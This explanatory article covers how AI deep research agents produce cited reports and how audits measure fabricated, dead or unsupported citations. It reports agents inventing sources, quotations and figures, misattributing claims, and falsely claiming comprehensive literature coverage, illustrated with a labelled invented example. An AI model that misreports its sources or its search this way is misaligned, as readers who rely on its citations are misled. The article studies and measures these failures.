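# Fabricated sources and claims in reports from deep research agents

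## How deep research agents produce a report, and how it can misstate its sources

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web over many steps, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. A search-augmented model, by contrast, is a language model that answers after a brief web search. A deep research agent may work for half an hour and draw on hundreds of pages, far more than most readers will open. Readers therefore take it on trust that the cited pages exist, that they contain what the report attributes to them, and that the agent searched as widely as the report implies.

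### Origins and launch warnings

Search-augmented models came before deep research agents. By early 2023, Bing Chat, perplexity.ai and similar services were answering questions in a few sentences with links. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four of these services in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* and defined the two measures of citation quality that most later work has adapted.

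In February 2024, Shao, Jiang and colleagues at Stanford introduced STORM, an academic forerunner of systems that write long reports, in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*. STORM collects the tables of contents of related Wikipedia articles and derives several perspectives on the topic from them. It then simulates conversations in which a "writer" with one of these perspectives questions an "expert", whose answers come from web searches. It turns the conversations into an outline, and the outline into an article with citations. The sentences that failed a citation check mostly contained bad inferences or loose paraphrases, and seldom contained invented content. Experienced Wikipedia editors also noticed that some articles asserted connections between facts that no source had connected.

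Google launched Deep Research, the first major commercial product of its kind, on December 11, 2024. In the announcement, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, Citron (2024) promised a report "with links to the original sources" and gave no warning that it might contain errors. The post's one caveat, that an early preview "might not work as expected", concerned a different model. Users did see a general notice under the chat window that Gemini can make mistakes. The Decoder's *Gemini's AI-powered Deep Research feature struggles with accuracy in early testing* described a test in which the tool misreported a source's speculation about how OpenAI trained its o1 model, although the source labelled it as conjecture in several places.

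OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), published on February 2, advertised output that was "fully documented, with clear citations", but it also had a section on limitations. According to that section, the tool could "hallucinate" facts (produce them without any basis) and draw wrong inferences, though less often than existing ChatGPT models in the company's internal tests. It could also confuse rumor with authoritative information, and it often failed to convey uncertainty. On citations, the section mentioned only minor formatting errors, and not the possibility that a well-formatted citation might lead to a page without the cited fact. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) listed hallucinations among the product's specific risk areas.

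Both companies have since changed the underlying models. Google's product runs on Gemini 3, according to its *Gemini Deep Research* page, and OpenAI moved its tool to a model based on GPT-5.2 in February 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *ChatGPT Deep Research*. In *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, Google describes a later agent for developers as "specifically trained to reduce hallucinations". The basic loop has changed less. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for researchers, finds that deep research agents increasingly follow the same sequence of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

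### One question through a single agent

Suppose a user asks whether planted roofs keep the rooms beneath them cooler in summer. In a single-agent design, one language model does all the work of answering and keeps it in one running transcript. The *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) classifies OpenAI's and Google's products as single-agent. But Google describes a planner and task models that share a common state, so the class isn't sharply defined.

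The agent first plans its research by splitting the question into parts. For a question about planted roofs, these might be indoor temperature, cooling bills and the effect of climate. Google's product lets the user revise the plan before the search starts. The agent hasn't read any sources yet, so any fact in the plan comes from the model's training. STORM likewise drafts its first outline from the topic alone and refines it after the research. If the outline has a heading on how long planted roofs last and the searches find nothing about it, the model may fill the gap from memory. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) describes STORM as drafting its cited sections from both retrieved references and the model's own knowledge, and the two look the same in the finished report.

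The agent then searches. Each search is a tool call, a single action the agent takes outside its own text, and it returns a list of page titles and addresses, usually with short extracts. A title often suggests what a page contains, and the agent can cite the page on that basis without opening it.

An agent must make another tool call to open a page, and the call may not return the text. OpenAI's launch post includes part of a trajectory, the record of an agent's plans, tool calls, retrieved text and notes, for a chemist's question about how gas mixtures dissolve in glassy plastics. The agent noted that two of the equations on one page might be images. Later it noted that a university repository's copy of a source might not display correctly, and considered using a search extract from elsewhere instead. A person would do the same, but if the final citation points to the full paper, a reader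 cannot tell that the agent had only an extract.

A model can take in only so much text at once, so the agent has to condense pages as they accumulate. Google's product can take in about a million tokens (word fragments) and has a retrieval system for calling back earlier material. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the company's agent loses text once the transcript passes 200,000 tokens, so it saves its plan separately. Other agents summarize or edit their own memory as they go. After that, the agent is working from a note about the page. If the note reads "rooms 2 °C cooler" and omits that the measurement came from six schools in one city, the agent can't restore that condition from the note when it writes the report. If the note lacks the page's web address, the agent has to work out again where the figure came from.

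The agent then writes the report. In the chemist's trajectory, it gathered some candidate references, proposed the sections of the answer, ran another search, and only then chose which four sources to rely on. Choosing citations after the content is risky because the agent then looks for a source that seems to fit a sentence it already intends to write. STORM instead retrieves the collected documents closest in meaning to each section's headings, then uses them to write the section. But it later makes another pass to delete repetition across sections, and that kind of rewriting can separate a sentence from its citation.

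Google's agent also critiques its own draft several times to improve what the company calls clarity and detail. This is not the same as checking the draft against its sources. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Autonomous Research Agents* that search, memory and self-critique help an agent explore but do not guarantee that anyone has independently checked a claim or citation.

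### The same question through an orchestrator

Other systems divide the job among several agents, with an orchestrator that directs the others and assembles the final report. In Anthropic's system for its Claude models, a lead agent sends out subagents to search in parallel, and a separate agent adds the citations after the research ends, according to ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude*. The citing agent therefore has to match finished sentences to sources that other agents found.

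*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of AI-Q, an open-source system from the chip company Nvidia. For the question about roofs, a planner would draw up an outline and the orchestrator would assign, say, indoor temperature to one researcher agent and cooling bills to another. Each researcher sends queries to a search service, which returns extracts from three pages for every query and a short answer that blends them. The researcher turns this material into a note with its own citations. The orchestrator then writes the report from the notes, the plan and a list of addresses and titles.

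The orchestrator thus writes about pages mostly from second- or third-hand accounts. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes an even longer chain, in which reader agents extract information, an aggregator combines the extracts into a "mini-report" for each task, and a writer works from the mini-reports. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone.

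Their examples from AI-Q show how claims end up without the sources that support them. A researcher's note on Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway cited the 1992 shareholder letter for a statement about keeping its major holdings, but the orchestrator paraphrased the statement and dropped the citation. In another case, a researcher reported that the accounting firm PwC was investing $1 billion in AI, roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release supported the $1 billion, but the percentage came from other documents that the researcher did not cite. Sometimes the orchestrator used a passage that had no citation in the researcher's note. In MS-Agent, another open-source system, final reports sometimes cited the internal labels of the agents' notes, which mean nothing to a reader.

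An early error can also steer later research. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, use the term "propagation" for cases where an agent bases later actions on content it made up earlier. If a subagent wrongly notes that planted roofs cool only the top floor, the orchestrator may order more searches about top floors, and the resulting pages will make the mistake look well researched.

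### The kinds of fault

An invented example can hold all the main faults in one paragraph. Imagine that the agent ran four searches on planted roofs and opened two pages. One was a city council's report on a trial at six schools, which gives the 2 °C result. The other was an encyclopedia article about how planted roofs absorb rainwater. The agent's report then contains this passage:

> In a trial at six schools, classrooms under planted roofs were on average 2 °C cooler than those under bare roofs, according to the encyclopedia article. Okafor and Lind's 2021 paper in the *Journal of Roof Ecology* found the same effect in private homes. Planted roofs also last about twice as long as bare ones. In its report on the trial, the council called the result "a turning point for school buildings" and put the saving on cooling at 14%. A comprehensive review of the literature found no study in which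 a planted roof made rooms warmer.

| Passage | What the agent had | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The 2 °C result, credited to the encyclopedia | The result, but on the council's page | Misattribution |
| Okafor and Lind's paper | Nothing; no such paper or journal exists | Fabricated source |
| Roofs that last twice as long | Nothing about lifespan | Unsupported claim |
| The "turning point" phrase and the 14% | The council's report, which contains neither | Invented quotation and invented figure |
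| The comprehensive review | Four searches and two opened pages | False coverage claim |

Most of these are commonly called fabrication, meaning content presented as sourced fact but unsupported by anything the agent retrieved. The term doesn't imply intent. In misattribution, support may exist, but in a source other than the one cited. To distinguish the two, Zhan and colleagues first compare a claim with the documents it cites. If those don't support it, they compare it with everything the agent retrieved. The claim is a misattribution if they find support there and a fabrication if they don't.

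Some of the five faults are much easier for a reader to catch than others. The link to the paper by Okafor and Lind fails when clicked, although a dead link alone is weak evidence of fabrication, since it may once have worked. The 14% is harder to catch because the cited page exists and is about the right trial, so only someone who reads it through will notice that the figure is missing. The coverage claim, a statement about how much the agent searched or read, has no page to check. The report also uses it to support an absence claim, that no study shows the opposite, which four searches could hardly establish. In *Deep research System Card*, a blog note on OpenAI's document of that name, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that checking references catches most hallucinations but cannot easily reveal what the agent's searches missed.

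A claim that no source supports may still be true. Planted roofs may well last twice as long, and the model could have learned this in training without having a page to cite. Hirsch and colleagues marked as a hallucination one sentence about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for safe food. Parts of it had no basis in anything the orchestrator had received, but some of those parts did appear in the study the sentence cited. Search-augmented models also often give correct answers that their sources don't support. The start-up Oumi analysed 4,326 Google searches and found, according to The Decoder, that the linked sources failed to verify 56% of the correct answers in Google's AI Overviews when they ran on Gemini 3. The share was 37% with the previous model, although that model gave fewer correct answers.

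A claim can also match its source and be false. If the council's thermometers were faulty, a report that cites the council for the 2 °C passes every citation check and is still wrong. OpenAI's warning about rumors concerns this case, since an agent can accurately reproduce a page that is wrong. Citation checks are useful for measuring whether a reader can trace a claim, but they don't establish whether the claim is true.

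### Citation precision and recall

Two numbers summarize how well a report's citations hold up. This is how they work when the unit is the claim, meaning one checkable statement taken from the report:

citation precision = cited claims that their sources support ÷ all cited claims

citation recall = claims with a supporting citation ÷ all claims that need a source

Suppose a report makes 40 claims that need a source and cites sources for 30 of them. Of those 30, 24 are supported by their sources, 4 have only dead links, and 2 link to live pages that do not support them. Precision is 24 of the 30 cited claims, or 80%. Recall is 24 of the 40 claims that need a source, or 60%.

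If the evaluator excludes dead links, the same report's precision is 24/26, or 92%. Excluding them is defensible because a dead link may once have worked, and nobody can tell what the page contained. But this also excludes fabricated addresses, which are the worst citations in the report. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the evaluator counted dead links.

Some papers call precision "citation accuracy". Some also combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. With the lower precision figure, the F1 score here is 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 ÷ 1.40, or about 69%.

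The original definition of precision was stricter than the one above, because Liu and colleagues counted each citation separately:

citation precision = (citations that fully support their sentence + qualifying partial citations) ÷ all citations

A citation that supports only part of a sentence counts toward precision only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. In the paper's example, a sentence states that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one source for each half. Both citations count, so combining sources does not lower precision, but adding unnecessary citations does. In another example, three sentences are fully supported but have eight citations among them, of which only three count. Recall is 100% and precision is 37.5%. If precision were calculated by claim instead of by citation, it would also be 100%.

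Recall depends just as much on which statements need a source. Liu and colleagues required one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", reasoning that what seems obvious to one reader may not be to another. Hirsch and colleagues exempted summaries, transitions and inferences from earlier text. If an evaluator exempted 8 of the uncited claims in the 40-claim report on these grounds, its recall would rise from 60% to 24/32, or 75%.

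### What an LLM judge does

Liu and colleagues employed 34 human annotators. Checking long reports by hand is slow, so most later studies use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Shao and colleagues used a small model, Mistral 7B, and Hirsch and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

The judge goes through the report piece by piece, deciding whether each sentence needs a citation and, if so, which citations belong to it. This can be unclear when a paragraph has a single link at its end. The evaluation program then supplies the text of the cited pages, either freshly downloaded or taken from the agent's log, and the judge rates how far they support the sentence. Its instructions forbid it to use outside knowledge. Without that rule, it might use such knowledge to pass a true claim that the cited pages don't support.

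The wording of the scale affects the result. Liu and colleagues defined full support as the source backing all the information in the sentence. Hirsch and colleagues adapted their prompt from an earlier project, LongCite, and it defines full support as the documents backing "most information" in the statement. A sentence with four correct details and one invented percentage could fail the first standard and pass the second.

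## Checks of whether cited links exist

The simplest test of a report's sources is to try its links. A program can do this for thousands of links without reading the pages or using an LLM judge. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used this test to estimate how many links fail and how many of the failed links point to pages that never existed.

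The two numbers differ because real pages often disappear. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that 25% of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. A dead link may therefore point to a page that the agent found in an outdated search index, or to one that disappeared after the agent wrote its report.

### How the audit classified a link

For the deep research reports, the program extracted every string that began like a web address. It first requested only basic information about each page, then requested the page itself if the server refused. The program identified itself as an ordinary browser because many sites block automated visitors.

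A link counted as not working if the server returned an error, the connection failed or the request timed out. Rao and colleagues made an exception for error 403, "forbidden", which academic publishers often send to programs while showing the same page to people.

The program then looked up every non-working address in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. Rao and colleagues classified a link as stale if the archive held a copy from any date, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it held none. "Apparently invented" is a safer description, because a missing copy is only indirect evidence that the page never existed. The link-checking tool they released with the paper uses the same lookup.

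In the example of the planted roofs, suppose the council has moved its report on the six schools, and the agent gave an address for Okafor and Lind's nonexistent paper. Both links return "page not found". The archive has a copy of the council's page from last year, so that link is stale. It has no copy of anything at the paper's address, so the paper counts as invented.

### The two samples

The reports came from *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Rao and colleagues analysed the existing output of ten systems: Google's and OpenAI's deep research agents and eight search-augmented models.

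Rao and colleagues report 53,090 links in this sample, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes systems they left out of the analysis. They had classed every link from three of those systems, including Nvidia's AI-Q, as invented, and took this as a sign that the systems had not really searched the web. AI-Q does search the web, so a fault in the data seems at least as likely.

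The second sample has 168,021 links from three search-augmented models, none of which is a deep research agent. The models answered questions from ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions by experts in 32 fields. The links came from the records of the models' search tools, not the text of the answers, so a dead link here reflects the search results more than what the model wrote. For this sample, Rao and colleagues report only non-working links by field. Their range for invented links, 3–13%, comes from the ten systems in the first sample.

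### What the audit found

Between 5% and 18% of each system's links did not work. The table shows seven of the ten systems.

| System | Links | Not working | Apparently invented | Stale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
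| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

Rao and colleagues found that 10.7% of the pooled links from two deep research agents were apparently invented, compared with 4.8% of those from eight search-augmented models. They conclude that deep research agents invent links at higher rates. But Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' links, so the pooled figure mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent apparently invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than that of the search-augmented models as a group.

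Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently invented 4.8% of its links when it answered after a brief search, and 13.3% when it ran as a deep research agent. OpenAI's agent, by contrast, had a lower rate than all four of the company's search-augmented models, whose rates ran from 5.4% to 8.8%, although those models gave only about 300 to 400 links each. Evidently, a long research process doesn't always produce more invented links. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend patterns from addresses it has read, and that OpenAI's may cite only pages it has visited. They could not test either idea because they lacked access to the companies' systems.

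The gap is wider when apparently invented links are counted per report. Google's agent gave about 113 links per report and OpenAI's about 41. At the measured rates, about 15 of Google's links would appear to be invented, compared with one or two of OpenAI's.

Rao and colleagues also argue that a high share of stale links suggests real searching over an old index, because a system that cites a page that used to exist has probably retrieved it from somewhere. The four OpenAI search-augmented models had no stale links. None of their roughly 110 dead links had an archived copy, and Rao and colleagues infer that the models fabricated them all. That is possible, but a quirk in the addresses, such as a tracking tag, could also have stopped the archive from matching any of them to its copies.

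Even the highest of these rates is lower than those for older models working from memory. Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who found that 55% of GPT-3.5's scholarly references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated.

### Differences by field and by number of links

In the ExpertQA sample, the share of non-working links ran from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology, with healthcare and medicine at 10.8%. The differences between models were larger. In medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, compared with 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's rate in mathematics was 4.0%. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical pages move or disappear often because guidelines change and health organizations rebuild their sites. The figures include both stale and invented links, so they don't show that models invent more medical sources.

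Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 cited more links per question than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a larger share of their links failed. Gemini cited about 11 links per question, and 4.2% of them failed. Claude cited 28, of which 9.4% failed, and GPT-5.1 cited 46, of which 8.5% failed. Without its many Reddit links, GPT-5.1's failure rate would be 10.4%. Reddit blocks bulk requests, so Rao and colleagues counted links to it as working after spot checks.

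Rao and colleagues say that, if anything, models that give more links are less reliable. Three models from three companies are too few to establish this, because the companies' search tools also differ. OpenAI's deep research agent is a counterexample, since it gave many more links per question than the company's search-augmented models and apparently invented a smaller share of its links. The data do show that a long list of links is not a sign of quality.

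### Why the estimate is not a lower bound

Rao and colleagues call their rates of invented links "conservative lower bounds", which would be right only if their errors lowered the rates overall. Some errors do lower them, but others raise them. For example, a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented once it goes offline, as they concede in the footnote defending the phrase.

How often this happens depends on how much of the web the archive holds. In *How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (2012), Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues sampled addresses from web directories, link-sharing services and search engines. They found that between 35% and 90% had a copy in at least one public archive, depending on the source. *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language* (2013) reports that the Internet Archive's coverage ranged from 79% to 98% across its samples.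 Both measurements are old, and neither concerns the kinds of pages that deep research agents cite.

The archive's coverage of news has recently worsened. Fortune (2026) reported that 241 sites, including those of the New York Times and USA Today, block its crawler. Looking up pages from the Des Moines Register brings up a message that the archive has excluded them, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, counted the archive's copies of 100 news homepages and found 1.2 million from January to mid-May 2025 but only 148,628 from then until October, Gizmodo reported. The archive's director blamed a breakdown in some of its projects and said that some saved pages were not yet visible. The count covers only homepages, but if articles were affected similarly, a real story from 2025 that has since gone offline could easily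 look invented.

The lookup can also miss a copy that exists. According to the Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine APIs*, an empty answer means that a page is "not archived or currently not accessible". In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Try to find link in archive.org when direct scraping fails*, a developer who tried to build on the service complained that it often returned nothing even when a copy was available.

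Some of the links counted as dead may have been live. Rao and colleagues opened 600 ambiguous links from the ExpertQA sample in a real browser and found that 89% led to live pages or to working sites that blocked access. They present this as support for a lower bound. But the main audit had counted failed connections as non-working, and of the 65 rechecked links whose connection had first failed, 52% led to working sites. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes similar false failures on the same benchmark, caused by timeouts and limits on the number of requests. If a live page fails to load in the audit and the archive has no copy of it, the audit classifies the source as invented.

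The audit can also miss invented links, mainly because of error 403. In the browser recheck, only 0.3% of the links with this error were plainly dead, but 84% showed a paywall or some other block. A block shows that the publisher's site is running but not that the particular article exists, so the audit would not count an address that an agent invented on such a site. Between 7% and 17% of links in the ExpertQA sample returned this error, depending on the model, so the audit could have missed many invented links. Some sites also return an ordinary page, such as their homepage, for any address. An invented address on one of these sites counts as working, or as stale if the archive saved that page and the site later went down.

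It is possible to work out how much the archive's gaps alone could matter. If the archive holds only a share *c* of the real pages that have died, the stale links it reveals are only that share of the true number, so:

invented links = non-working links − (links found to be stale ÷ *c*)

This assumes that the audit identified non-working links correctly and that no invented address has an archived copy.

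| Share of dead real pages in the archive | Google's agent: invented | OpenAI's agent: invented |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 12.0% | 1.9% |
| 65% | 10.5% | about 0% |

Google's figure hardly depends on the archive, whose coverage would have to fall to 28% before missing copies could explain all of the agent's apparently invented links. OpenAI's figure is much less reliable, since coverage of 65% would be enough. The large difference between the two agents therefore remains after the correction, but the audit cannot establish that OpenAI's agent invented even 3% of its links.

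### Newer systems and wrong-paper citations

Both agents in the audit date from 2025. Du and colleagues took their benchmark's reference reports from the April 2025 version of Google's agent. The audit appeared a year later, so some pages had probably gone offline after the agents cited them.

More recent results are better. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that they consistently gave working links to relevant pages. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) found that over 99% of citations by three models led to real records, but about 15.9% of the real citations did not support their claims.

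Jeong gave unsolved biomedical questions to three models with downloadable weights (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) and let them consult ten research databases for up to ten rounds. The models cited registered clinical trials and articles in PubMed, an index of biomedical research, by ID number. They did not write long web reports, so their results do not directly update the figures for Google's and OpenAI's agents.

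About 35 of the 4,863 identifiers (0.7%) did not exist. Jeong's first count was more than ten times too high because the program counted temporary refusals from overloaded databases as missing records. The corrected version distinguished "found", "not found" and "try again", a safeguard that the link audit lacked. GLM-5.1 did much worse than the other two models. About 15% of its identifiers did not exist, and most of those were trial numbers it had generated from memory.

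The overall rate is low partly because PubMed numbers its records serially, so a wrong number will usually belong to some other real article, whereas an invented web address will usually lead nowhere. One of the models in Jeong's test wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective and named the right trial, but the PubMed number it gave was for a study of eye disease, an error that a link check would miss.

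Jeong calls these "wrong-paper" citations. An LLM judge looked for them by checking whether the title and abstract of each of 4,649 real records supported the claim. It found full support for 37.4%, partial support for 46.7% and no support for 15.9%. The term "wrong-paper" is a little misleading, since the no-support group can also include the right paper cited for something it doesn't establish.

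The 15.9% depends on the judge and on the mix of models. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, gave a rate of 10.6%, and people without medical training who checked a small sample also flagged fewer citations than the main judge. Reading only abstracts does not seem to have inflated the figure, because a check of 149 citations against the full text gave 16.1%. DeepSeek-V4 supplied 72% of the citations and had the lowest rate, 13.1%. The rate was 20.2% for Qwen3.6 and 56.7% for GLM-5.1, though GLM-5.1 supplied only 97 citations.

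On these figures, a link check of 1,000 citations would catch about 7 bad ones and pass between 105 and 158 other bad ones. One good citation in an answer is also weak evidence that the rest are good. Among answers that contained a wrong-paper citation but still met the benchmark's standard for citing real evidence, Jeong found that 73% also contained a citation that supported its claim.

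## Checks of whether cited pages support the claims

A link check would miss the invented 14% saving in the planted-roofs example. Catching it requires comparing the sentence with the cited page. Several teams automated this comparison in 2025 and 2026, and all of them found that a sizeable share of cited claims were unsupported, though their estimates of that share differ. In four audits from 2025, between 50% and 81% of the citations from Google's agent supported the claims they were attached to. The audits used different questions and product versions, as well as different rules for what counts as a claim, a citation and support.

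### How the checks work

Most auditors split a report into claims, download the page cited for each one, and have an LLM judge decide whether the page supports the claim. The share of claims that pass is the citation precision, which some papers call "match rate" or "Fact Check".

Every step of a check involves a choice that can change the result. For example, a cited page might support only half of the sentence "Classrooms under planted roofs were 2 °C cooler, which cut cooling bills by 14%". The sentence fails if the auditor treats it as one claim, but half of it passes if the auditor splits it in two.

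How partial support is counted can change the result even more. In the biomedical test by Jeong, precision would be 84% if a yes-or-no judge passed citations that supported only part of a claim, and 37% if it rejected them. The result also depends on which judge is used. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automated checkers on the same outputs, and the share found unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

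### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PwC tested 14 models for *Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026. They ran every model inside a research agent with web search, with instructions that set the citation format and a minimum amount of searching. The results therefore apply to the models, not to products such as ChatGPT's deep research.

The questions came from a pool of 130, drawn from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a test of web browsing. Each model may have answered only 30 of them, because the reported percentages of queries that produced a report with citations (83.3%, 96.7% and so on) are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which wouldn't be expected with 130 queries.

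A conventional program, with no language model involved, extracted the sentences and their citations. Each pair of sentence and citation then went through three tests:

- **Link Works:** the address returns readable content.
- **Relevant Content:** an LLM judge finds that the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
- **Fact Check:** an LLM judge finds that the page supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates, or is consistent with them. The sentence fails if the page contradicts it or lacks the information, or if the judge is uncertain.

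| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
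| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Three models with downloadable weights scored between 24% and 51% on the last test and produced a usable cited report for only 17% to 40% of queries.

GPT-5.4's citations almost always link to working pages on the right topic, but by this measure the pages support the sentences that cite them less than half the time. Newer models did not consistently score higher. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet improved by 7 points between versions.

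Onweller and colleagues suggest that models that cite more sources are more likely to mix them up. OpenAI's models cited the most and scored between 39% and 59%. In a separate experiment with two models, cited pages supported the claims less often as the number of tool calls rose.

The scoring rule probably makes these figures look worse than a reader would judge them. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding sentences in the passage that have no citation of their own. Consider this example:

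> Schools spend heavily on cooling. Planted roofs also muffle street noise. In the council's trial, they kept classrooms 2 °C cooler [council's report].

Most readers would take the citation to cover only the last sentence, which the council's report supports. The program tests all three sentences against that report, so if the report mentions neither spending nor noise, the passage scores one out of three. The rule is reasonable because language models often put a single link after several sentences that rest on it. But it also means that some uncited sentences lower precision, when they would normally lower recall.

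Testing each pair of sentence and source separately has a similar effect. If a sentence cites one source for its first half and another for its second, each source supports only half the sentence, and both pairs can fail. Liu and colleagues' definition would count both citations as good.

The length of the extract may also affect the scores. The judge for topical relevance received only 5,000 characters of each page, less than a thousand words. The paper doesn't mention a limit for Fact Check, but a judge given the same extract would have missed any support further down the page. For these reasons, the scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often a model misrepresents a source.

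### Comparing every statement with every source

When a cited page doesn't support a claim, another source on the list may still support it. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cases by comparing every statement in an answer with every source the system listed. The researchers, from Salesforce and Microsoft, released the audit in September 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

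Of the 303 questions, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies, and 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine. Scripts entered the questions on the companies' public websites, so the answers were those an ordinary user would have seen in August 2025. GPT-5 split the answers into statements and judged whether the sources supported them.

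The method fills in two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix records which sources a statement cites, and the factual support matrix records which sources support it. This table lays one grid over the other for an invented answer about planted roofs:

| Statement | Council's report | Encyclopedia | Roofing brochure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classrooms were 2 °C cooler | Supports | Cited | Supports |
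| Planted roofs absorb rainwater | Cited | Cited and supports | – |
| Planted roofs last twice as long | Cited | – | – |

The answer misattributes the temperature claim, because the council's report supports it but the answer cites the encyclopedia. No listed source supports the lifespan claim. Checking only the cited pages would fail both claims without distinguishing the wrong citation from the unsupported claim.

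Narayanan Venkit and colleagues calculate eight measures for each answer, five of them from the grids:

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports, out of all relevant statements | 1/3 |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that the answer never cites, out of all listed sources | 1/3 |
| Source necessity | The fewest sources that could support everything the full list supports, out of all listed sources | 2/3 |
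| Citation accuracy | Citations whose source supports the statement, out of all citations | 1/4 |
| Citation thoroughness | Accurate citations, out of all the supporting pairs in the grid | 1/3 |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help to answer the question, out of all statements | 3/3 |
| One-sided answer | Whether an answer to a debate question gives only one side | – |
| Overconfident answer | Whether a one-sided answer also has the most confident tone | – |

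The results for the six deep research modes varied enormously:

| System | Sources listed | Never cited | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 0.0% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 14.5% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| You.com ARI | 198.6 | 0.0% | 62.9% | 39.3% |
| You.com deep research | 57.2 | 66.3% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
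| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 57.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |

The unsupported share was between 23% and 47% for four search-augmented services, including ordinary Perplexity and Bing. Among the deep research modes, only OpenAI's had a lower share.

You.com's deep research mode listed about 57 sources per answer but never cited about 38 of them. The company's ARI mode produced the longest source lists and cited every source, but most of its citations did not support the statements they were attached to.

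Several of these figures look unreliable. For three systems (GPT-5 deep research, You.com ARI and GPT-5 with ordinary search), the shares of relevant and of unsupported statements add up to exactly 100%. The two measures are unrelated, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence, and one may have been calculated from the other by mistake. Perplexity's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Its answers had about six citations each, of which 58% were accurate, yet almost none of its relevant statements were supported by any source. For Gemini, the paper's table gives a citation accuracy of 50.3%, but its text gives 40.3%.

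The audit excluded sources it could not access, which could also raise the unsupported shares. About 15% of the addresses led to paywalls, error pages or other failures. A statement that relied on one of these sources would count as unsupported unless another source supported it.

Later work on shorter answers also found that support often exists somewhere other than the cited page. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that cited sources support most of the claims that have any support. But for a substantial fraction, the support was in a page cited elsewhere in the same answer, and for others it was in a search result the answer never cited.

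ChatGPT's claims scored 3.47 for factual accuracy when their own citation supported them, 3.35 when another cited page did, and 3.33 when only an uncited search result did. Claims that none of these sources supported were less accurate. A misattributed claim therefore seems nearly as likely to be true as a correctly cited one, though readers will have trouble confirming it.

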